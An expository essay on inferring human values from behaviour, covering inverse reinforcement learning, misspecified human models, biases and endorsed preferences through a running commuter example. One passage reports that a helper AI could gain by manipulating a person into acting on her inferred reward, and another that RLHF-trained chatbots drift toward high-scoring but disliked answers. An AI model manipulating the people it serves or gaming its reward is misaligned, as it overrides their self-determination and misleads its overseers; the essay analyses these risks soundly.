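The only unknowns here are the values $v_1$ and $v_2$ at each of the $|S|$ states, $2|S|$ in total. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this linear system has rank $2|S|-1$. The rank can't be higher, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change anyone's choices.

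Passing this test may not be enough in practice. If the bus lane made the bus early on only one morning in a hundred, the commuter would take the bus on 80.3% of mornings instead of 80%. The equations would still determine $x$ and $y$, but the analyst would need tens of thousands of mornings to detect the change. Cao and colleagues note that when two environments are nearly indistinguishable, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

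Some rewards stay hidden however many environments the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues proved this for problems in which part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. From the commuter's choices, the analyst can learn how rain affects her preference between bus and train, but not how much she dislikes rain itself, because she can't choose a dry day. A helper could plan her journey without knowing this, but would need to know it to advise her on whether to move to a sunnier city.

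Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits behaviour in the observed environments will lead to optimal behaviour in a particular new environment, even if it isn't the true reward. An analyst may therefore not need the whole reward function.

### When nobody knows how she plans

All these remedies assume that the analyst knows how the commuter turns her rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. Their analyst knows the commuter's policy and environment perfectly, as in Christiano's problem, but doesn't know her planner. A planner $g$ takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy $g(R)$. A decomposition $(g,R)$ is *compatible* with her policy $\pi$ if $g(R)=\pi$.

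Their opening theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to let the planner ignore the reward and always produce the given policy $\pi$. For example, the commuter might want above all to lose her job, but have a planner that never acts on this wish.

Some compatible pairs are especially easy to construct. Suppose she takes the bus from Monday to Thursday and the train on Fridays, without exception. Armstrong and Mindermann's three *degenerate* pairs would then be:

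| Planner | Reward function | What it implies for a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows her weekly pattern | 0 for everything | Nothing is better or worse for her |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She already does exactly what she wants |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Any other choice would be better for her |

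They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward in any compatible pair gives another compatible pair, called the *reversed* pair. Suppose the sensible explanation is that she prefers the train, but thinks it runs only on Fridays and doesn't want to be stranded at the station on other days. In the reversed explanation, she hates the train, would love to be stranded, and always picks what she expects to like least. So from Monday to Thursday she gives up what she thinks is a chance to be stranded, and on Fridays she takes the train she hates.

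These pairs make the same predictions in every situation. Observing a rational person in a second environment can narrow down her rewards, but it can't distinguish between them here, because every pair reproduces her whole policy, including what she does after the bus lane opens.

A helper who doesn't know her reward function can't guarantee good results either. Let $\text{Reg}(\rho,R)$, the *regret*, be how far a helper's policy $\rho$ falls short of the best possible result when her true reward function is $R$. Using a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any $\rho$,

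$$\max_{R}\,\text{Reg}(\rho,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\rho',R}\,\text{Reg}(\rho',R).$$

If the bus and the train can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to a person on a single morning, a helper who sends her by bus risks a regret of 2, which occurs when the bus is worth −1 and the train 1. Tossing a coin lowers the greatest possible expected regret to 1, and no rule can lower it further. This is the worst case over all possible reward functions, including absurd ones, so it shows that her behaviour gives the helper no guarantee of doing better, but it doesn't show that the helper is likely to do this badly.

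Armstrong and Mindermann connect the result with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises. It also has a probabilistic form. The probability of her policy given a reward function is an average over planners,

$$P(\pi|R) = \sum_g P(\pi|R,g)\,P(g),$$

so the analyst has to decide how probable each planner is before looking at her behaviour. If the analyst puts no restrictions on $P(g)$, her behaviour can support any reward function.

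### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. This principle might seem to rule out the theory that a commuter loves being stranded. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether it does using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something.

Running a planner on a reward function gives a policy, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a little more code to produce the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a few lines of code can turn a program for the commuter's weekly pattern into a planner that always follows it, or into a reward function that gives her reward for following it. All three are therefore among the simplest compatible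 pairs. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which such operations take little code. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the simplest pairs, but support this with qualitative arguments rather than a proof.

One of these arguments is that a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has to quantify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

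A sensible explanation of the commuter's behaviour would also need judgements about which behaviour is irrational, and those judgements vary. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds. The explanation would therefore contain information about whoever judged the commuter's behaviour, as well as everything in her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have long looked, without success, for a simple rule that derives values from behaviour.

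If the conjecture is right, simplicity counts heavily against the sensible explanation. A standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length, so a pair that takes 100 more bits starts out about $10^{30}$ times less probable. Both pairs predict her behaviour perfectly, so observing it cannot change that ratio.

The conjecture could be wrong, though. The shortest program for her behaviour might compute what she believes and wants and then choose an action, which would make the sensible pair about as short as any other. But the degenerate pairs would be about equally short, because a planner that ignores its input could contain the same program. Which pair had the highest prior probability would then depend on small differences in code length. The theorems allow for such differences, and a difference of ten bits changes the prior probability by a factor of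 about a thousand.

Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple doesn't exclude them either. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a commuter ignores rewards early in the week and is greedy after that.

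### Objections and other kinds of evidence

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. They reply that a reasonable language should make simple operations short, although researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable. The invented language wouldn't help an analyst, because its designer would already need to know the sensible pair.

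A more practical objection is that people constantly infer each other's aims without a complete table of behaviour, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to people too, so people who reach the same conclusions must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. For example, most people would assume that a commuter who groans as the train pulls away wanted to catch it, whereas a degenerate pair treats the groan as just another action to reproduce.

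An AI system that shared people's assumptions could draw the same conclusions they do. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions would be enough, with data supplying the rest. These assumptions might be rules about which planners are plausible, or about which choices a person would stand by after reflection. But agreement between people doesn't prove that their shared assumptions are correct, and the studies by Miller and by Slovic and Tversky show that people don't always agree.

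A reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, suggested assuming that people learn from experience. The reader imagined a small child who is given a cupcake and a cricket, eats the cricket and cries. If by the fiftieth time the child reliably eats the cupcake and smiles, an observer could infer that the child prefers the cupcake. The assumption works well here, but it would also count a smoker's growing habit as evidence that she wants to smoke.

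Evidence from inside the brain might not settle a person's values either. In the same post, Armstrong describes a machine that keeps pressing one button until someone flips a switch, and then presses another. Anyone can read its whole program, but at least three accounts of its goal remain possible. It may want to press the original button, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the other button, with the switch releasing it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys pressing.

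Another reader objected that such a machine has no more values than a retractable pen. Armstrong replied that many human values are similarly swayed by influences that may or may not be relevant to them. But if some human choices are like the pen, there are no values behind them for any evidence to reveal.

Examining the process behind a decision helps more when different parts of that process have different functions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with an excellent hand. Bob can beat her only if he has four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may have called because she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he would.

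Her call is the same in both cases, but different programs would produce it. One would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half. The other would calculate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below half. An analyst can tell these programs apart only by knowing what their variables represent, and a brain has no labelled variables. A neuroscientist would have to assume which brain activity represents an estimate and which represents a desire. This may be easier to check than an assumption about a person's whole planner, because researchers can test whether the activity changes with the cards or with Bob's behaviour.

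An analyst might also try to infer people's values from what the brain evolved to achieve, since some biases may have been good ways of using limited mental effort in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think that this would be extremely difficult, and that it wrongly assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for. Christiano similarly argues that a principled answer to what the human brain optimises would most likely be something like reproductive success. A helper that accepted this answer would have to treat a couple's use of contraception as a mistake.

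### When a helper can change the person

A person's complete policy also includes what she would do after being manipulated. Suppose a bus company's app shows the commuter frightening stories about train crashes until she stops taking the train. One explanation is that she is rational throughout, and her reward function favours the bus once she has seen the stories. Another is that her reward function still favours the train, and the app has made her act against it. Both explanations reproduce her behaviour before and after she saw the stories.

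The ambiguity matters more if a helper can choose whether to manipulate the person it is helping. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a helper can gain by overriding her choices even when it has inferred her reward function correctly. If she makes mistakes, manipulating her into acting perfectly would produce more of that reward. Their model can't represent self-determination, so it leaves out the harm of losing it.

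### Predicting choices in new circumstances

Real observers don't have Christiano's table, so they also have to predict what someone will do in circumstances they haven't seen. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out to what extent an observer can do this for an AI system from its past behaviour. They assume that the system picks the action it expects to be best, that the observer can see the outcome the system is trying to achieve, and that the system has learned the real effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer doesn't know what else the system believes about how the world works.

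One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which has two possible levels, also affects recovery. In the observed data, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment A cures half of these patients and treatment B cures all of them. The AI must now treat patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at that level. If the system believes that A would cure all of them and B none, it will expect A to cure 80% of patients overall and B 40%. If it believes the opposite, it will expect A to cure 20% and B 100%. The advantage it expects B to have over A could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 percentage points, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

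Prediction is easier when the new circumstances resemble the old ones. Suppose 90% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1, and among them B cured 80% and A cured 50%. Those patients would put B ahead by 27 percentage points, and the rest could change this by at most 10 points in either direction, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose B. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, past behaviour does not rule out either treatment.

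Bellot and colleagues also looked at what happens when the observer can't see exactly what the system is trying to achieve. Suppose the system has its own standard for a successful treatment, and at least 90% of the patients recorded as cured also meet that standard. In the original example, the system's advantage for B could then be as low as −64 points instead of −40. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's standard relates to the records, the limit falls to −100 points, the lowest possible value, so the system's behaviour rules out nothing. An analyst studying the commuter starts from this position, because nobody records how satisfied the commuter is when she reaches her desk.

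## How errors in the model of a person distort the inferred values

Every model of a person is partly false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a slight error in a model of someone's behaviour can cause a large error in the values inferred from it. If it can, no realistic model will be good enough; otherwise, better psychology will gradually produce better inferences. Researchers have proved results supporting both answers, and much of the difference comes from how many reward functions they let the analyst consider.

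### Mistakes about actions, information and plans

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described three things an analyst can get wrong about a person: the actions open to her, the information she has and her long-term plans.

If the analyst doesn't know that the commuter's station has closed for repairs, the analyst will think the commuter could have taken the train and infer that she dislikes it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) found that wrong assumptions about a person's options can be catastrophic, as Skalse and Abate report. An analyst can also misjudge what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine software that learns from a video in which someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. Labelling the blow as an ordinary action assumes that it reveals the pilot's values, and more video can't test that assumption.

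Wrong assumptions about what a person knows distort the inferred values in a similar way. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an analyst who assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Even models that allow for false beliefs seldom allow for forgetting, so an analyst using one may infer that a person who keeps forgetting her password enjoys resetting it.

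Values are hard to infer from long-term plans because the reward comes much later than the work. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her goal could predict all 100, but if it gets two days wrong, it scores lower than the first model, even though the first is wrong about what she values. Records often make this worse by leaving out the goal. A website may log a student reading course notes every evening, but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result.

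One could object that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as which notes the student rereads before the exam. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain. For example, linguistic theory suggested that models built on the tree structure of grammar should best predict the next word in a sentence, but simpler models that treated language as a sequence of words did better.

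They also simulated a person with nine days to write a paper, who put it off until the last day. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never, because waiting only lowers the reward. After she had waited six days, a model that allowed for noise but not for procrastination assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of her interest returned to roughly its starting value. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

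### When a small error stays small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures how wrong a model is by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour. This is the average, over the person's real choices, of the logarithm of the ratio between each choice's true probability and the probability the model gives it. For a commuter who takes the bus on 80% of mornings, the divergence is 0 if the model predicts 80% and 0.83 if it predicts 20%. The reward is described by a set of numbers $\theta$, whose true value is $\theta^*$. The analyst's estimate, $\tilde\theta$, is the value that makes the recorded choices most likely under the assumed model.

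One negative result covers any problem with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any finite record of choices and any limit on the divergence between the model and the person's behaviour, however small, there is a possible person whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards the analyst considers. This person's behaviour stays within the limit in every state and for every reward, and the recorded choices are her most likely ones.

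Suppose the commuter can leave home at any moment between eight and nine, and $\theta$ runs from 0 if she likes leaving early to 1 if she likes leaving late. She likes leaving early, but during one window of under four billionths of a second, shortly before nine, she is a billion times as likely to leave as the softmax rule predicts. She leaves in that window on fewer than one morning in a thousand, so the softmax model is almost exactly right about her. But the analyst has a record of only one morning, when she did leave in that window, and infers from it that she likes leaving late.

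Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely because her quirk affects exactly the choices that the analyst recorded. Recording more of the same commuter's mornings would reveal the quirk, but the theorem implies that for any longer record there is another such person with more quirks.

Their positive result makes two assumptions. The true reward must be the only one that fits the record best under the true model, and both the true and the assumed policies must be *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

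$$E\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[\text{KL divergence in state } s\big].$$

The left side averages over the records she might have produced, and the right side over the states she visits, given her true reward. The bound applies to the squared error, so the error can shrink more slowly than the divergence. If $c=1$, a divergence of 0.01 allows a typical error of 0.14, and a divergence of 0.0001 allows 0.014.

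Sensible behaviour can violate the log-concavity assumption. Hong and colleagues give an example on a three-by-three grid where moving up is best if $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

They also bounded the divergence that particular mistakes can cause. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the analyst assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

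where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. A similar bound holds for false beliefs about transition probabilities. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6, more than four times the divergence from getting the commuter's bus share backwards. It guarantees that the divergence disappears as the analyst's discount factor approaches hers, but it is too loose to be much use before then.

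In experiments, the reward error shrank steadily as the model improved. On three small grids, simulated people chose between a nearby prize worth 1 and a more distant goal worth 3, with lava on the way and a 30% chance of slipping at each step. Some underestimated the risk of slipping and others were short-sighted. The researchers also used the Lunar Lander game, where the analyst had to infer the position of the landing pad. To test the effect with real behaviour, they trained a network to imitate 10 human players, then gave the analyst a series of models ranging from a near-optimal player to the imitation itself. The inferred position became more accurate as the model got closer to the imitation.

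These conditions favoured the analyst, who had to infer only one number, from 64 candidates on the grids and 32 in the game. Most of the wrong reward functions that might have fitted the behaviour weren't among the candidates.

### Which models tolerate which errors

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how a person's real behaviour can differ from the assumed model without misleading the analyst about her reward function. They assumed that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, that the analyst considers every possible reward function, and that the analyst knows the person's policy exactly. They used two criteria for whether the analyst is misled. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same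 order, which matters if a helper can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

| Assumed model | Same best policies if | Same ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Softmax, planning as if later choices will be perfect | Every action is possible and the best ones are the most likely | Only the noise level is wrong |
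| Softmax, allowing for noise in later choices | A condition with no simple description holds | Only the noise level is wrong |

The middle row shows that a softmax model doesn't need to capture the exact pattern of a person's mistakes, as long as she chooses the best action most often in every state. Ordinary carelessness meets this condition, but the reluctant smoker and the commuter who habitually walks to the wrong stop don't, because their most frequent choice is the worse one.

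A wrong noise level does little harm because it only rescales the inferred rewards, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The 2022 result required the inferred and true rewards to have exactly the same best policies, so it left open whether a small error in the discount factor would cause only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, addressed this question using STARC, a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. They proved that any error in the discount factor, however small, can put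 the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from the true one. The theorem requires that actions affect what happens next, and that the assumed model's predictions don't change under potential-based shaping, which adds reward when a person enters a situation and subtracts it when she leaves. All three models in the table meet the second condition.

### A wrong discount factor at the café

An example adapted from Skalse and Abate shows how this happens. On her way to work, the commuter can walk straight to the office or stop at a café first, and she stops on 80% of mornings. If the direct walk is worth 0, the café route must be worth 1.39 noise units to her. Suppose that the stop itself is worth 1.39, walking on to the office afterwards is worth 0, and her discount factor is 0.9.

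The analyst assumes 0.89. One reward function that then fits her behaviour perfectly gives her 179.39 for entering the café and −200 for leaving it:

$$179.39 - 0.89 \times 200 = 1.39.$$

With her real discount factor, the same function gives

$$179.39 - 0.90 \times 200 = -0.61,$$

so a helper that used it to plan for her would send her straight to the office every day. The advance payment and the repayment cancel only at the discount factor that the analyst assumed.

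The example also suggests why small errors needn't be disastrous in practice. To reverse her preference in this way, the penalty for leaving the café must exceed 139 if the analyst assumes 0.89, 13.9 if the analyst assumes 0.8, and 3.5 if the analyst assumes 0.5. An analyst who ruled out penalties above 139 would therefore avoid the reversal when assuming 0.89, but could still make it when assuming 0.5. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward.

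Wrong transition probabilities have the same effect when rewards depend on outcomes. Suppose the train is worth 2 to the commuter whether or not it is late, and it is late on 5% of mornings. An analyst who thinks it is late on 10% of mornings could infer that a punctual train is worth −9 to the commuter and a late one 101, since 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 101 = 2. At the true rate of 5%, this reward function gives the train an expected value of −3.5.

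In a further theorem, Skalse and Abate proved that if a model's predictions vary continuously with the reward, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar rewards, whatever the cause of the small difference in behaviour. Under the softmax rule, a person who takes the bus on 50.1% of mornings and one who takes it on 49.9% have opposite preferences. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of rewards that cancel out, leaving only a tiny preference. Confusing these two people does little harm if they choose carefully, since neither cares much whether they take the bus. But a very noisy person could split her mornings almost evenly and still care a great deal.

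### Reconciling the theorems

Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate proved that its effect can be large. Both results are correct because they rest on different assumptions. In the café example, every pair of payments that cancels at the assumed discount factor fits her behaviour equally well, so the log-probability is flat in that direction instead of curved. This makes the constant $c$ zero and the bound infinite.

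Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in real problems, and for not establishing when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring the error by the ordinary distance between rewards, since two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their bound is reassuring when an analyst has good reason to consider only a few features, such as fare and travel time, but it offers little to an analyst who wants to learn a person's values from scratch.

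Two more recent papers largely leave this picture unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that softmax behaviour under some reward close to the true one explains the person's choices in every environment. The learned reward then works about as well in new environments as the person does, apart from error due to limited data. This assumption fits someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, but it wouldn't fit a commuter with the wrong timetable, because no single reward close to her true one would explain her choices both before and after the timetable changed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to calculate rewards and bounds its errors, but only within the softmax model. If that model is wrong, the method still produces a definite reward, which may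 not be the person's own.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

A person's bias can help an analyst infer their values if the analyst models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with different biases and scored each inference by its *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better, and an analyst who starts with 64 equally likely candidate rewards and learns nothing scores 4.16.

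One study tested biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and misjudging one's control over events in 20 randomly generated environments. Given enough data and the right model, an analyst could learn more about the reward from a biased person than from a rational one, at some strength of every bias except one based on prospect theory. Optimism helped the analyst most.

A driving simulation shows why. An analyst had to infer which of four candidate rewards a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward she had, so the analyst learned almost nothing from watching her. The log loss was 1.383, compared with 1.386 for guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road if she valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. The analyst's log loss for her was 0.690, about what it would be after narrowing the four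 candidates to two.

Noise can be informative in the same way. A perfectly rational commuter who prefers the bus takes it every day, whether her preference is slight or strong. If her choices are noisy, she takes the bus more often when her preference is stronger, so how often she takes it shows how strong the preference is.

The benefit disappears if the analyst treats a systematic bias as noise. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the person follows a softmax model could then be worse than ignoring her behaviour. On one grid, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An analyst using the softmax model infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one. Confident mistakes like this can give a higher log loss than learning nothing. With two candidates for the person's values,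 an analyst who gives each a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69, while one who gives the true candidate only a 1% chance has a log loss of 4.6.

Rough models of a bias often did much better than softmax. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough, even if the analyst got its strength wrong. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming noise. But Chan and colleagues calculated these results with accurate planning methods on small problems. Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner, and lost more from its inaccuracy than they gained from learning the bias. An analyst can also learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only with a precise model of the bias, which nobody has for real people.

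### Acting on an uncertain model

An analyst who doesn't know which model is right can keep several. As before, two explanations fit the commuter's 80% bus share equally well. Either she prefers the bus by 1.1 units, or she doubts that the train will run and would prefer it by 4.7 units if she knew it always did. Suppose the helper gives the first explanation a probability of 70%, and the commuter's choices are equally noisy under both.

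| What the helper does | Average gain over the bus |
|---|---|
| Acts on the more probable explanation and sends her by bus | 0 |
| Averages over both and sends her by train | 0.3 × 4.7 − 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.64 |
| Finds out which is true, then chooses | 0.3 × 4.7 = 1.41 |

Averaging over the models is better than picking one, and finding out which is right is worth another 0.77 units every morning. But the averages depend on the 70%, which didn't come from her behaviour. Weighting models by how well they predict can also favour the wrong one, as with the 99 boring days. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying particular attention to predictions closely tied to the reward, such as what she does on day 100.

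The right explanation of a person's behaviour may not be among those a helper considers, so the helper should be less certain than its models imply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of that training method, makes this argument about chatbots. A reward model may fit the raters' labels well, but training then pushes the chatbot towards responses unlike those the raters saw, where the scores may be wrong. The chatbot can end up giving repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score highly but that people dislike. The survey favours methods that penalise responses whose reward estimates are less reliable.

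Another cautious approach is to look for a policy that does well under every reward in some class. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) uses this approach for a different kind of error, in which the learner can't reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. The drawback of caution is that a helper that avoids whatever it is unsure about will tend to leave the commuter on the bus, because that is what it has seen her take.

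Asking her avoids that problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes that robots correct misaligned rewards by seeking targeted explanations. The most useful question is one to which the competing models predict different answers. Either commuter might say yes to "Do you like the bus?", but "Would you take the train if it ran every day?" would distinguish them. Asking the procrastinating writer on the sixth day would also have helped, because she could have said that she cared about her paper.

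Asking a person what she values won't settle the question when her answers conflict with her actions, as when a smoker says she wants to quit.

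## Endorsed values

When a smoker says she wants to quit and then lights a cigarette, a helper must decide whether her words or her behaviour better show what she values. One approach is to use the value she *endorses*, the one she would stand by under specified conditions of information and reflection. Philosophers and economists have proposed different conditions, and the choice between them can change what the helper should do.

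Two other people make useful test cases. One is a contented woman who learned as a girl that school was for her brothers, and who says she has no wish to study. The other is a patient who agrees to an operation when his surgeon says 90% of patients survive it, but refuses when the surgeon says 10% die.

### Four definitions of endorsement

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked at what people want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to refrain. If she wants to act on the desire to refrain, she has what Frankfurt called a *second-order volition*, and smoking goes against it. He contrasted this unwilling addict with a willing one, who would try to restore her craving if it faded, and with a "wanton", who doesn't care which desire she acts on. All three might smoke equally often. Gary Watson (1975) objected that a desire about desires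 is still only a desire, so Frankfurt needed to explain why it has more authority than the craving.

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, relied on choices instead. They separated the options $X$ from the circumstances $d$ in which someone chooses, such as the time of day or the wording of the question. If $C(X,d)$ is what she picks, then $x$ is unambiguously better for her than $y$ when

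$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every admissible } (X,d) \text{ in which } X \text{ contains both } x \text{ and } y.$$

In other words, she never picks $y$ when she could have $x$. A situation is inadmissible if there is independent evidence that she misunderstood her options in it. Suppose the smoker turns down cigarettes in the morning and accepts them in the evening. If both situations count, neither option is better for her. Abstaining is better if the analyst excludes the evenings because cravings distort her judgement, but smoking is better if the analyst excludes the mornings because she has forgotten how good a cigarette is. The result therefore depends on the analyst's normative assumption about which situations produce errors.

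People could also judge their own choices. Gilboa (2010) suggested showing people the principle their choices break, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. If people then change their choices, they regard the original ones as mistakes, and if they persist, they regard them as reasonable. A smoker who sees that she has broken her plan to quit could throw the packet away or drop the plan, and her response might differ between morning and evening.

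Armstrong proposed combining all of a person's values in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, an approach he developed into a research agenda in 2019. An AI system would list statements she might agree with, such as "I like smoking" and "I want to be healthy". Each statement $v$ has a weight $w(v)$ for how strongly she holds it, and an endorsement $e(v,R)$ for how far it approves or disapproves of a reward function $R$. The system then maximises

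$$\sum_R \max\Big(0,\ \sum_v w(v)\,e(v,R)\Big)\,R.$$

Because the combined weight can't fall below zero, disapproving of a goal can remove it but not reverse it. Someone who says she isn't worried about her weight may no longer care about being slim, but that doesn't mean she wants to be fat.

Statements can also endorse or reject each other, possibly in a circle. Armstrong deals with this by putting them in an order, letting each one adjust only those after it, and averaging the results over all possible orders. Suppose the smoker's craving for cigarettes has a weight of 0.8, her wish for health 0.5, and her rejection of the craving 0.4. The rejection comes before the craving in half the orders, where it lowers the craving's weight to 0.4. The average is 0.6, so smoking still outweighs health. If the rejection had a weight of 0.8, the average would be 0.4, and health would outweigh smoking.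 A single rejection, however strong, can at most halve the weight of a craving, which an unwilling addict might find too lenient.

| What counts as endorsed | Smoker | Contented woman | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she or he wants to want | Not smoking, if she is unwilling | Life without school | Perhaps nothing |
| Choices free of identified error | Depends on which situations count | Life without school, unless her upbringing counts as an error | Neither option |
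| Choices kept after seeing an inconsistency | Whatever she keeps | Life without school, as nothing is inconsistent | Whatever he keeps |
| Values weighted by values about values | Depends on the weights | Depends on the futures considered | A compromise between his two reactions |

The contented woman is a hard case because her wants, choices and principles all agree. The philosopher Jon Elster (1983) called preferences that shrink to fit what is available *adaptive preferences*. An analyst can reject hers only by assuming that her upbringing distorted her values. But everyone's values come partly from their upbringing, so the analyst needs a reason to correct hers and not her brothers'. Offering her a free term at school with no obligation to stay would give her information and a real option. If she then wanted to continue, though, she might have acquired a new value at school rather than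 discovered one she already had.

Armstrong's method is meant to predict such changes. His example is a person with no opinion on liposuction, who would oppose it after hearing that "lazy people can cheat" this way and accept it after hearing that "efficient people can optimise". The AI system would average the opinions this person might form in futures where the system hasn't unduly influenced her. Armstrong says that defining those futures is vitally important and that he hasn't fully done it. Without that definition, it is unclear whether the contented woman's relevant futures include a visit to a university.

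### Experiments that ask people to revise

Researchers have mostly studied revision with rules of rational choice, because they can show people exactly where they broke one. The statistician Leonard Savage (1954) proposed that an outcome two options share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Suppose someone draws one of 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
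| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Option D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B but D over C. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By Savage's rule, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. The economist Maurice Allais, who devised the problem, thought the popular choices were reasonable. Savage first made the same choices himself, then changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

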